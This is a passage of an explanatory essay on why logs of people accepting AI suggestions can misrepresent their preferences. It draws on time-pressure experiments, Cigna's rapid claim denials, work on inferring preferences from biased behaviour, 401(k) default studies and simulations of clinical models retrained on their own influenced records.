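The work of refusing has changed too. A developer who dislikes an agent's code can ask for another version instead of writing one by hand, but she still has to explain what was wrong, wait, and read the new version. An agent's changes may take far longer to read than one grey line of suggested code.

### Experiments with time pressure

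In an experiment on time pressure, the 40 freelancers built small web applications, half with a limit of one hour and half with four. Developers in the one-hour group reused the AI's output more or less directly in 25.6% of their interactions with it, compared with 11.9% in the four-hour group. They rejected the output in 15.6% of interactions, compared with 22.8% in the four-hour group. An AI model assigned these labels and agreed with human judges about 81% of the time.

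Simpler measures did not clearly separate the two groups. AI wrote 15% of the one-hour group's code and 5% of the four-hour group's, but with so few people that gap could be chance. The researchers' own measure did separate them. They used an AI model to estimate how many steps an average person would have needed without AI, then calculated the share of steps that the tools had saved. The estimated share was 45% in the one-hour group and 31% in the four-hour group.

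*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment that measured what happens when the advice is wrong. Its 316 participants solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw timers, including one that showed a recommended time of 60 seconds per puzzle.

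When the advice appeared along with the puzzle, people followed 41% of the wrong or second-best recommendations without time pressure and 59% with it. Under time pressure they also worked faster, averaging 41 seconds a puzzle instead of 76, and their overall score hardly changed (77% without timers and 74% with them). When people had to give their own answer before seeing the advice, time pressure raised the share of these recommendations they followed only from 36% to 44%.

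Swaroop and colleagues also cite a study by Cao and colleagues with a nearly opposite result. People in that study answered before seeing the AI's advice, and giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on it less. The two findings fit together if time pressure pushes people towards whichever answer takes the least effort, which is the AI's before they have answered and their own afterwards. If this is right, a developer would need to know what the software does when a supervisor takes no action before assuming that she accepts more when she is busy.

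Time pressure may also affect how people work after it ends. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off every five minutes. Once people had worked under time pressure, they kept working in much the same way after the timers disappeared. Decisions logged when a supervisor has plenty of time may therefore still reflect habits formed under time pressure.

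Experts also defer more to AI under time pressure, though the effect in one study was modest. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it), the average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it.

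Wrong advice led the professionals to abandon correct judgements in 19 of 280 cases (7%) both with and without the countdown. The errors in those cases were larger under time pressure, averaging 28 percentage points instead of 19, but 19 cases in each condition are too few to be sure of the difference. Rosbach and colleagues add that time pressure in real laboratories usually comes from the number of cases rather than a countdown, so people may behave differently there.

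In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people judged whether two photos showed the same person, then saw a facial recognition system's answer and could change their own. They changed their answer in 17.7% of cases after seeing the photos for two seconds and 14.8% after seeing them for ten. They did not accept significantly more of the system's errors after two seconds than after ten, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

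This experiment limited how long people could look at the photos, but not how long they could take to answer. Refusing the system's advice therefore took no extra time. They probably relied on it more because they had seen less, which makes this closer to deference than to workflow pressure. A deadline at work can cause both at once.

The opposite approach is to remove the reward for answering quickly. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people whose stated trust in an AI was above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds after seeing its recommendation before they could decide. They over-relied on it less and made more accurate decisions. Accepting immediately no longer saved them time, but the pause may also have helped by giving them a chance to think.

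Extra time doesn't always improve decisions, though. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice. This is only a correlation, and people may have taken longer over questions they found confusing.

### Denials signed in 1.2 seconds

Medical claim reviews at Cigna, an American health insurer, show how fast sign-offs can become. ProPublica, reporting with The Capitol Forum, described a process called PxDx, in which software checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was on a list of conditions for which Cigna would pay for that test or treatment. If it wasn't, the software marked the claim for denial and a Cigna doctor signed the denial. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Internal records showed that doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022,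 spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February. Spending one minute on each claim would have taken about 2,017 hours, but those two months have only 1,416 hours in total.

Doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases. Alan Muney, who helped develop the process, said that making doctors review each denial manually would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more doctors. Speed alone doesn't show why the doctors signed, since a doctor who trusted the software or had stopped paying attention could have been just as fast. But with this many cases and a monthly scorecard, opening a file took time and lowered the doctor's recorded speed, whatever the doctor thought of the claim.

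Cigna (2023) called the media's portrayal of the process inaccurate. In a longer reply, Cigna says that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that doctors have no incentive to deny claims. It also says its doctors review the claims whose codes don't match. According to Becker's, in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, the company's position is that a physician reviews claims individually and receives no more than 50 at a time.

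The 94% figure is compatible with ProPublica's account, because it describes claims that the software paid without a doctor's signature. An average of 1.2 seconds is harder to reconcile with individual review. If a few claims took an hour to review, the rest would have averaged even less than 1.2 seconds.

One of the denials was for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on appeal, but an outside doctor who reviewed the patient's medical record found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Few of the other denials would have been reviewed this way, since Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal.

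Cigna says the software only matches codes and uses no AI or machine learning, so it does not learn from the doctors' signatures. But a developer who trained a model on them would have 300,000 apparent medical judgements, each signed by a qualified doctor, and most could reflect only the original list of codes.

### Whether saving time is a preference too

One could object that a supervisor who accepts a proposal to save time does prefer to accept it. She knows what her time is worth, and nobody is better placed to decide whether a small improvement justifies another half hour's work. On this view, a developer who disregards her acceptance replaces her actual preference with the one she would have without deadlines.

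The objection is right that her choice may be rational, but she has chosen the proposal together with the time it saves. Suppose an agent writes a function that works but will take her 20 minutes longer to maintain than one she would write herself. Writing her own would take 30 minutes, so she saves 10 minutes overall by accepting the agent's version.

If she judged the function correctly, her acceptance shows that its faults matter less to her than the 30 minutes she saved. It doesn't show that she prefers it to the one she would have written herself. If the next version of the agent can write either function in seconds, accepting the worse one no longer saves her time, so she would want her own version. But if the system has learned that she prefers the other one, it will keep giving her a function that she accepted only because she was busy.

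The same mistake can change how a system ranks proposals. For example, suppose a long function has a value gain of −1 and saves the programmer 3 units of effort, while a one-line fix has a value gain of +1 and saves her 0.5. With *k* = 1 and no default, she accepts the function 88% of the time and the fix 82% of the time. A system that learns from her acceptances will rank the function higher, although she likes only the fix. The mistake favours proposals that would take a lot of work to replace, whereas other effects of training on acceptance can favour short suggestions.

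The objection holds when the system will be used under the same time pressure as in the record, and when the supervisor who saves the time also bears the consequences. A tool that predicts which completions a programmer will want during a rushed release can reasonably learn from other rushed releases. Following the AI can also be the best policy under time pressure. In the alien puzzles, people with timers scored 74% when they saw the AI's advice at the start and 51% without the AI. In the face-matching experiment, the system's answers improved accuracy most when people had seen the photos for the shortest time. Someone who accepted advice in those conditions might well endorse that choice later, with time to think.

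When someone else bears the consequences of a decision, a supervisor's acceptance is much weaker evidence that she agrees with it. A doctor who signs a denial of coverage for a test without opening the file saves her own time and her employer's money, while the patient may have to appeal or pay the bill. All things considered, she may prefer to sign even if she doesn't believe the test was unnecessary.

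## Whether acceptance records alone can reveal the cause

A developer who knows that people accept proposals out of trust, tiredness or haste can't always tell from the log which of these was responsible. A supervisor who likes what she accepts and one who has stopped reading can leave identical records, and collecting more of the same data doesn't help tell them apart.

In the log-odds model, a supervisor accepts 90% of some kind of proposal when *k* × gain and her default log-odds add up to about +2.2. Many pairs of numbers do:

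| *k* × gain | Default log-odds | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| +2.2 (she likes these proposals) | 0 | 90% |
| +0.2 (she hardly cares) | +2 | 90% |
| −1.8 (she would rather refuse them) | +4 | 90% |

A larger log would show whether the true rate is 90% or 89%, but not which row is correct.

Comparing proposals helps only a little. If her default is the same for two kinds of proposal, the kind she accepts more often must be worth more to her, but the developer still can't tell whether she would rather accept either kind than refuse it. Even the ranking can be wrong if accepting one kind saves her more effort, as with the long function and the one-line fix.

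### Splitting behaviour into preferences and decisions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general version of this result. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives the value she places on each action in each situation, and a planner, which is the rule that turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all her reasoning, habits and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together. The proof assumes that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer would provide no new information.

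Take a supervisor who reviews a coding agent's changes, some sound and some faulty, and keeps all of them. Here are four explanations:

| What she wants | How she decides | What a system acting on this would propose |
|---|---|---|
| Every change the agent makes | She picks what she wants | Anything |
| Nothing in particular | She presses Keep whatever she sees | Anything |
| None of the changes | She picks what she doesn't want | Nothing |
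| Only the sound changes | She presses Keep out of habit | Only sound changes |

All four predict every click correctly. Any set of preferences can do the same if it is paired with the rule "do what this person does, whatever she wants".

Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't solve the problem. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits can generate the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The first three explanations are close to that minimum, because each adds only a line or two to the program for the behaviour. The fourth also has to specify what counts as sound code, which makes its program much longer. Choosing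 the shortest program would therefore rule out the explanation that is probably true.

Choosing the simplest explanation also can't distinguish a supervisor's preferences from their exact opposite. If an explanation fits the records, so does one that reverses both what she wants and how she acts on it, and the reversal adds little more than two minus signs to the program. In the example, "she wants only the faulty changes and presses Keep out of habit" fits as well as the fourth explanation and is about as simple, but a system acting on it would propose only faulty code.

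### How much the argument proves

Two parts of the argument are less certain than the rest. First, the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that any reasonable language can express their simple explanations briefly, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". Second, it is a conjecture that the true explanation is usually complex. They support it by pointing out that a full account of someone's biases would have to explain, for example, why an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for chocolate more than what she will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so behaviour alone doesn't seem to settle that question.

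One natural objection is that many of the wrong explanations are absurd, for example, that a supervisor carefully works out what she wants and then does the reverse. A developer can rule this one out by assuming that people are at least roughly competent at getting what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann agree that such assumptions can help. They write that their result is "no reason for despair" and hope that a few minimal assumptions, with enough data, will be sufficient. People constantly infer what others want and often reach the same conclusions, which the paper says shows that they share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. The paper calls these normative assumptions because they are about what counts as a mistake.

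The main difficulty with acceptance records remains even after the developer rules out absurd explanations. A supervisor might accept changes because she likes them or because she presses Keep out of habit, and both explanations are plausible. The developer needs an assumption that distinguishes between them. Assuming that she is roughly competent is not enough, because roughly competent people can do either.

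Opposite preferences can also both plausibly explain the same decision. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand, and the winner takes the money. She may want to win and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and think his confidence means he has that pair.

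An observer who could inspect Alice's reasoning would know which explanation was right. In practice, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, we would watch her play when she already knew Bob's cards. We would still have to assume, for example, that she wants the same thing in both games, but such assumptions are much easier to accept than a complete theory of Alice. Researchers have tried both building better models of how people decide and observing the same choice under different conditions.

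### Modelling a known bias

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built false beliefs and temptation into their model of a person. They represented temptation by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *d* days away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value. Here *k* is the strength of the discounting, and is unrelated to the *k* in the log-odds model. With *k* = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today, so the person takes $100 now. But she prefers $110 in 31 days (worth $3.44 today) to $100 in 30 days (worth $3.23), and then switches to the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

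Evans and colleagues use a simulated person who goes out to eat three times as a test case. She ends up at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once, and on the café trip she takes a long detour that avoids passing the doughnut shop. The detour makes little sense if she prefers doughnuts, but a model that treats her choices as rational apart from random errors infers that she does. The model that allows for temptation gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café. The researchers also showed the three trips to 50 people, and 54% said she prefers the café.

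Neither figure is far above half, so three trips aren't enough to settle the question. But the example shows how a record can contain evidence against its most common choice. A programmer who accepts nearly every suggestion but switches the tool off before writing security code might be making a similar detour. This wouldn't show up in an acceptance log, which has no entries for the time when the tool was off.

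The method works only if the developer has included the right bias in the model. If the programmer switched the tool off because it was slow, a model that includes only temptation will attribute her decision to the wrong cause.

### Learning the bias from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid assuming a particular bias in advance by training a neural network to learn how a person plans (*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*). They simulated people moving around small grids with rewards on some squares. Some of these people planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or prone to temptation. Half of them also made random errors.

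Learning both preferences and planning from scratch would run into Armstrong and Mindermann's result, so Shah and colleagues added assumptions. They assumed each person plans the same way across similar tasks. In one version of their method, they also assumed the person is close to optimal, and started from a network trained to imitate a perfect planner. In the other, they used some tasks where the person's preferences were already known to learn how she decides.

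Each method's score was the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the preferences the method inferred. Assuming perfect planning scored 67% on average, and assuming mostly rational choices with random noise scored 80%. Of the two learning methods, the one that started near optimal averaged 86% and the one with some known preferences averaged 90%.

When Shah and colleagues removed the near-optimal starting point, the score fell to 3%. Yet this version best predicted what the simulated people would do in new grids. For example, it predicted 72% of a perfect planner's moves, compared with 64% for the version with the starting point. This experiment shows Armstrong and Mindermann's result in practice. The model that predicted behaviour best had learned almost nothing about what the simulated people wanted. A developer who tests a model of supervisors only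 by how well it predicts their clicks could fail to notice that it has learned equally little about what they want.

Learning the planner also reduced accuracy, because the network was only an approximation. For perfect planners, an exact model of planning scored 98%, while the learned models scored about 87%. But the exact model scored only 9% when the person also made random errors, which the model did not allow for. Shah and colleagues concluded that for the foreseeable future developers will need to compromise between learning from data and building in known biases. Their experiments used simple grids and involved no real people.

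### When a bias makes behaviour more informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much it matters to model a person's bias correctly. They simulated people with a range of biases in small artificial environments, then calculated what an ideal observer would conclude about their preferences. Treating a biased person as merely noisy could lead to worse conclusions about her preferences than ignoring her behaviour and keeping the original guess. An observer who knew the type of bias but not its exact strength still did better than one who assumed noise.

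In the log-odds model, too, a rough estimate of the default can reduce the error. In the earlier example, a developer who assumed a default of zero put *k* × gain at +2 when it was really −1. A developer who knows that the supervisor leans towards accepting, but guesses a default of +2 instead of the true +3, puts it at 0, which is still too high but much closer.

Chan and colleagues found that people with some biases revealed more about their preferences than perfectly rational people did, if the observer modelled the bias correctly. In their driving example, a rational driver merges and stays in her lane whether or not she cares about speed. A short-sighted driver who cares about speed starts to overtake, so the observer can infer her preference. Random errors can also help, because a perfectly rational supervisor accepts every proposal that is even slightly better than refusing. With *k*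 = 1 and no default, a noisy supervisor accepts 62% of proposals with a gain of 0.5 and 95% of those with a gain of 3, so her acceptance rates show how much she likes each kind.

Acceptance records can reveal a supervisor's preferences only if her decisions vary with what she wants. If she accepts everything without looking, even a perfect model of her habit can't recover her preferences from the records, and the developer has to change something about the situation.

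### What happened when a company changed the default

Economists have studied such a change in retirement saving. Many US employers offer a 401(k) plan, in which employees put part of their pay into a tax-favoured retirement account. Employees who don't join might have decided against it or never got round to filling in the form. The number who join doesn't distinguish between these two reasons.

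Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American health care and insurance company that changed how employees joined its retirement savings plan on 1 April 1998. Until then, employees joined by filling in a form or making a phone call. From that date, the company enrolled new employees automatically unless they opted out. It put 3% of their pay into a money market fund, a low-risk investment, and they could change the amount or the fund at any time.

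Among employees who had been at the company for 3 to 15 months, 86% of those enrolled automatically were in the plan, compared with 37% of those hired in the year before the change. The company had also dropped a one-year waiting period, but Madrian and Shea found that this made little difference. *For Better or For Worse*, a later study by Choi, Laibson and colleagues, found participation above 85% at all three firms it examined with automatic enrolment.

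Of the automatically enrolled employees, 61% were saving exactly 3% of their pay, all in the money market fund. Only about 1% of earlier employees had chosen that combination. A developer who read the new records as preferences would conclude that most employees wanted a plan that almost no earlier employees had picked when they had to choose for themselves.

The default even affected people who would probably have joined anyway. Madrian and Shea calculate that if it had only brought in new savers, about 53% of the new employees would have been saving 3%. The actual figure was 65%, so roughly one new employee in eight had apparently accepted 3% when they would otherwise have chosen another rate.

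Some of this was delay, because the share of automatically enrolled savers who had changed nothing fell from 92% to 57% over their first 15 months. But some employees also seem to have chosen the default fund because they took it as the company's recommendation. The default did not apply to longer-serving employees, who had to choose their own investments. Yet those who joined the plan after the change were much more likely to choose the money market fund, which was the default, than those who had joined before it.

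### Separating preferences from the default

The comparison shows that the default affects many choices. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) works out what the same comparison reveals about preferences.

Suppose a code editor shows each programmer one pending edit, with buttons to keep or discard it. For half the programmers, chosen at random, the editor keeps the edit if they do nothing. For the other half, it discards the edit if they do nothing. In the first group 90% of edits go through, and in the second 40% do. ("Default" here means what the software does when nobody acts, which may differ from the programmer's own default response.)

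If nobody acts against the default out of contrariness, there are three kinds of programmer:

| | Share of programmers | When keeping is the default | When discarding is the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps | 40% | Keeps | Keeps |
| Always discards | 10% | Discards | Discards |
| Follows the default | 50% | Keeps | Discards |

The 40% who keep the edit when doing nothing would discard it must be the ones who always keep. Likewise, the 10% who discard it when doing nothing would keep it must always discard. The groups are random, so these shares apply to both, and the remaining 50% follow the default. Among the programmers who choose consistently, 40 out of 50, or 80%, prefer to keep the edit. In general,

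share of consistent choosers who prefer acceptance = *L* / (*L* + 1 − *H*)

where *H* is the acceptance rate when acceptance is the default and *L* is the rate when refusal is the default. The developer never has to observe the same person under both defaults.

Overall, between 40% and 90% of people prefer to keep the edit. The share is 40% if everyone who follows the default would rather discard it, and 90% if they would all rather keep it.

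The result depends on four assumptions:

1. The default doesn't change what people want.
2. The people who face one default are no different from those who face the other, which random assignment ensures.
3. Anyone who would make the same choice under both defaults prefers what she chooses.
4. Nobody is contrary, keeping the edit only when the default is to discard it and discarding it only when the default is to keep it.

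These are normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs. An observer can't establish the third from behaviour, but it is far weaker than assuming that every acceptance reveals a preference.

The result is still useful if the fourth fails. If 10% of the programmers were contrary, the same figures would mean that 30% always keep the edit, none always discard it and 60% follow the default. All the consistent choosers would then prefer to keep the edit. When the formula gives more than half, as here, contrary people can make its result too low but not too high. But the range for all the programmers widens to between 30% and 100%.

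Deference is a more serious problem, because it can violate the first and third assumptions. A programmer who trusts the agent completely will press Keep even when doing nothing would discard the edit. She counts as a consistent chooser who prefers the edit, although she has only repeated the agent's opinion. If 15 of the 40 who always keep are doing this, only 35 consistent choosers have used their own judgement, and 25 of them, or 71%, prefer the edit. Someone who presses Keep by reflex, or because discarding the edit means writing the code herself, is also wrongly counted as preferring the edit. Changing the default identifies people who go along with it, but not people who would accept the proposal either way. Goldin and Reck give a similar warning about any bias that affects choices equally under both defaults.

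A programmer who treats the default as advice violates the first assumption, because the default has changed which option she thinks is better. Goldin and Reck consider this unlikely at the company that Madrian and Shea studied, partly because employees who chose for themselves did not move towards the 3% contribution rate. Madrian and Shea's evidence concerns the choice of fund, so both observations can be correct if people took the default as advice about investing but not about how much to save. Programmers may well take it as a recommendation when an editor keeps the agent's edits by default.

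### Extending the result to everyone

The developer in the example knows that 80% of consistent choosers prefer to keep the edit. To apply that figure to everyone, the developer must also assume that people who follow the default have the same preferences, on average, as people who don't, which Goldin and Reck call consistency independence. If only 30% of the people who follow the default would prefer to keep the edit, the overall figure is 55%. If only 10% of them would, the overall figure is 45%, and most programmers would rather discard an edit that 90% of them let through.

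Tiredness would be harmless if it were unrelated to the edit's quality. But suppose programmers are most tired late in a long session, when the agent is working on the hardest part of the task and making more mistakes. They would then follow the default on the edits they would be most likely to discard if they were fresh. The same thing happens if programmers follow the default because the code is unfamiliar and they can't see what is wrong with the edit.

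Deference could raise or lower the figure. A programmer may leave the default in place because she trusts the agent, which has worked well on her kind of code. In that case, she might have kept the edit if she had read it. Or she may trust the agent because she has never learned about its mistakes. Without evidence, the developer can't assume that people who follow the default are more or less satisfied with the edits.

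Goldin and Reck used pension data to examine whether employees who followed the default differed from those who didn't. In their sample, 49.1% of employees enrolled when they had to opt in and 85.9% when they had to opt out, so 63.2% were consistent choosers, of whom 77.7% preferred to enrol. They then compared employees by pay, age, sex and race. In groups with a larger share of consistent choosers, a larger share of those choosers preferred to enrol. Both shares were about 40 percentage points higher among the best-paid employees than among the worst-paid. The employees who followed the default were therefore probably less keen on the plan than those who didn't.

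What the data imply about all employees depends on how much one is willing to assume:

| Assumption about the employees | Share who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| Some may be contrary | At least 35% |
| None are contrary | 49–86% |
| None are contrary, and those who follow the default are no keener to enrol than the rest | 49–78% |
| People follow the default when little is at stake for them | 69% |
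| Those who follow the default resemble consistent choosers of the same pay, age, sex and race | 75% |
| Those who follow the default resemble consistent choosers in general | 78% |

The last three rows, like the second and third, assume that nobody is contrary. They give single figures, but the precision comes mostly from the assumption. A developer who reports 78% without mentioning the assumption is relying on the strongest one in the table, which the comparison between groups suggests is false.

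Further variation can replace some of these assumptions. Goldin and Reck propose changing something that affects how many people follow the default but not what they want, such as time pressure. Suppose the code editor gives another set of programmers ten minutes instead of one, again with both defaults, and now 70% of edits go through when keeping is the default and 45% when discarding is. The results are:

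| | One minute | Ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep | 40% | 45% |
| Always discard | 10% | 30% |
| Follow the default | 50% | 25% |

The extra time led 25% of the programmers to choose consistently instead of following the default. Only 20% of this group, or 5% of all programmers, prefer to keep the edit, compared with 80% of those who chose consistently from the start. The share of all programmers who prefer to keep the edit is now known to be between 45% and 70%, which rules out the 80% that the developer would have reported by extending the first result to everyone.

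This again assumes that the extra time doesn't make anyone who had been choosing consistently start following the default, and that it changes only how carefully people choose, not which edit they would want on reflection. Programmers may also keep the habits they formed under time pressure, as the people in the alien-medicine experiments did when their timers disappeared. If the same programmers had just worked under the one-minute limit, the ten-minute results could understate how many would choose differently with time to think.

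## What happens when a system is retrained on acceptances

Suppose a system makes 1,000 proposals, 100 of them wrong. The supervisor accepts all the good ones and catches 15% of the wrong ones, so she refuses 15 proposals and accepts 985. A developer who assumes she refused every error will think the system is 98.5% accurate, when it is 90% accurate. The 85 errors she missed are in the log as acceptances. If the developer trains the next version on that log, the algorithm will treat them as correct answers.

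### Which errors survive

Retraining on this log doesn't necessarily make the system less accurate. The supervisor has removed 15 errors and no good proposals, so 91.4% of what she accepted is right. A new version that reproduced that mix would be slightly more accurate than the old one, but its remaining errors would be harder to catch.

Say that 20 of the 100 errors are obvious, such as code that doesn't run, and 80 are subtle. The supervisor catches three quarters of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. If each version reproduces the mix of proposals that she accepted from the version before, this happens:

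| Per 1,000 proposals | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| Subtle errors | 80 | 81 | 82 |
| Refusals | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Apparent accuracy | 98.5% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Actual accuracy | 90% | 91.4% | 91.7% |
| Catch rate | 15% | 4% | 1% |

The supervisor's catch rate falls even if she stays just as careful, because the errors she can recognise have almost disappeared. In practice she would probably become less careful too, since people look less hard for things they rarely find.

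Retraining can also make a system more confident in its errors. Suppose a system estimates a 55% chance of a nodule on each of 100 similar scans, and 55 do show one. It proposes "nodule" for all 100. Radiologists correct 15% of the 45 errors, or about 7, so the record lists 93 nodules. A model that fits this record will estimate a 93% chance of a nodule on such scans. The original estimate was accurate, and a system that sends doubtful cases to an expert would have sent these scans. After retraining, it probably would not. Adding 100 similar scans that radiologists had labelled without the system would lower the new estimate to 74%, which is still too high.

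### A simulation with intensive-care records

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulates a feedback loop of this kind using about 31,000 records from an American hospital's intensive care unit. The model predicts whether a patient will die. If it wrongly predicts death and the doctors believe it, they may give palliative care, which relieves symptoms, instead of a treatment that would have saved the patient. The patient then dies, and the record appears to confirm the prediction. The simulation assumes that a wrong prediction of survival has no such effect, because that patient gets treatment and dies anyway.

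The simulation repeats these steps for each new batch of patients:

1. The current model predicts who will die.
2. For each patient who survived but whom the model expected to die, the program changes the recorded outcome to death with probability γ. This number represents the clinicians' trust in the model, and γ = 1 means they always follow it.
3. The program retrains the model on the altered records.
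4. It resets the threshold, which is the level of risk at which the model predicts death. It chooses a threshold that wrongly flags a fixed share of the recorded survivors, such as 20%.
5. It tests the model on separate patients whose outcomes it never alters.

A model's false positive rate is the share of survivors it wrongly flags. In a test with a simple statistical model and full trust, this rate kept rising over about 50 updates, even though step 4 was supposed to hold it at 20%. The AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks cases, stayed about the same. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

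A simplified calculation shows how both can happen. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients would survive with treatment, and the model wrongly flags 180 of them (20%). All 180 die, which leaves 720 survivors on record. To flag 20% of those 720, the program has to lower the threshold until the model flags another 144. At this threshold the model flags 324 of the 900 patients who would survive, or 36%. After another batch, it flags 49%. The model still ranks patients in the same order, so its AUC has not changed.

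The full simulation differs because the risk scores change and the older, accurate records slow the process. Keeping the threshold at its starting value made the problem worse.

But when Adam and colleagues retrained a different type of model each year, its AUC fell below that of a version trained on 1996–97 records and never updated. Without the feedback loop, yearly retraining gave much better results than never updating. A hospital therefore risks losing accuracy whether or not it updates its model.

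False positives rose considerably more slowly when clinicians trusted the model less. In the simplified calculation, clinicians who follow the model half the time would bring the false positive rate to 28% after one batch instead of 36%. In a simulation, clinicians also adjusted their trust, relying on the model less as its false positive rate rose. This helped with one type of model but not with another. They judged the model by its false positive rate on the original, unaltered records. For the second type, that rate fell as the threshold rose, so they trusted the model more while it got worse on new patients.

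False positives rose slowest when each update used all the records, including those from before deployment, and fastest when an update made one small adjustment using only the newest batch. Retraining on only the past year's records was also among the worst methods, although earlier research had recommended it for keeping up with changes in hospital data.

Adam and colleagues then tried discarding suspect records before each update. Dropping every new patient whom the model had predicted would die worked best, and came close to removing exactly the false deaths. Dropping recorded deaths at random, in proportion to the apparent excess, worked nearly as well. Dropping the model's lowest-confidence predictions of death did worse than dropping at random. The best method's success is hard to interpret because it raised the AUC on these records even without a feedback loop.

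### False labels that look normal

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the same team, mostly assumed full trust and compared neural networks of different sizes. With accurate labels and enough data, the largest network outperformed the simplest model. But with the feedback loop and an initial false positive rate of 20%, the largest network deteriorated much faster because it was flexible enough to learn the false labels. At an initial rate of 10%, size made no clear difference.

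They also compared two ways of halving the number of false labels, either having clinicians correct a random half of the model's false positives or raising the threshold until the model made half as many. Random correction preserved the model's performance much better. Raising the threshold removes only borderline errors and leaves the ones the model is most confident about, while random correction removes some of both. This suggests that a supervisor who checks only the doubtful proposals will protect the next version less than you would expect from the share of errors she catches.

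Three standard methods for finding bad labels did not help much when tested on data about people's incomes and credit risk. On the income data, all three found randomly placed errors more often than chance, but had more trouble with errors from the feedback loop. On the credit data, none beat chance at finding the loop's errors. A random error stands out because similar cases have a different label, but a feedback loop tends to mislabel similar cases in the same way, so its errors are harder to spot.

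For the same reason, Adam and colleagues warn that a model can appear stable or even seem to improve when developers test it against the recorded labels, while its real performance declines. Hospitals often test a model in a silent trial, where clinicians don't see its predictions about new patients. Such a trial can't reveal a feedback loop, because the predictions don't affect anyone's care.

### When correct warnings spoil the record

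A model's correct predictions can also distort its future training data. Suppose it correctly warns doctors that a patient is likely to die, and they save her. Her record now shows signs of danger followed by survival, so the next model learns to underestimate the risk those signs indicate.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this with data from 130,000 patients in the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and the intensive-care database that Adam and colleagues used. They set each model's threshold to flag 90% of the patients who died. In the intensive-care data, when only 5% of the correct warnings saved a patient, one round of retraining raised the share of survivors wrongly flagged from 56% to 73%. The share averaged 52% over all the rounds, compared with 40% if the model had no effect on care. The Mount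 Sinai data gave similar results.

Vaid and colleagues also assumed that some patients died of neglect after the model had correctly classed them as safe. They limited this to 1% of such patients, but these deaths may still explain part of the decline. A few deaths among people who looked healthy make it much harder to flag 90% of all deaths without also flagging many survivors.

Neither removing the patients whose care the model had changed nor flagging those patients for the new model fully restored its performance. A model that prevented kidney injuries, which can lead to death, also made the hospital's records less useful for training a separate model to predict deaths.

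Evidence from a working system suggests a smaller effect. CHARTwatch, a model at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, has warned staff about deteriorating patients since 2020. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) used a review of 100 consecutive alerts to set the assumptions for a simulation. They estimate that each retraining would lower the AUC by less than 2%, though the losses would add up. Vaid and colleagues had found a drop from 0.82 to 0.74 after one retraining, even with a smaller share of warnings preventing harm.

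These clinical studies all concern patient outcomes that care has altered, which differ from sign-offs. If a radiologist signs a false finding of a nodule, the patient still has no nodule, and a biopsy or a second reader can correct the record. Nobody can find out whether a patient who died in palliative care would have survived with treatment. Outcomes can also make a harmful model look good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes models that stay accurate after deployment even though their use harms patients, and adds that a loss of accuracy may mean a model is helping.

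However, a false sign-off is much easier to produce than a false death, which requires a doctor to change the treatment and a patient to die of it. A supervisor can accept a false nodule with a click. In the first simulation's terms, a supervisor who catches 15% of false findings has a γ of 0.85. She may also sign reports that miss a real nodule, so sign-offs can reinforce both false findings and missed ones.

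### What a reward for acceptance favours

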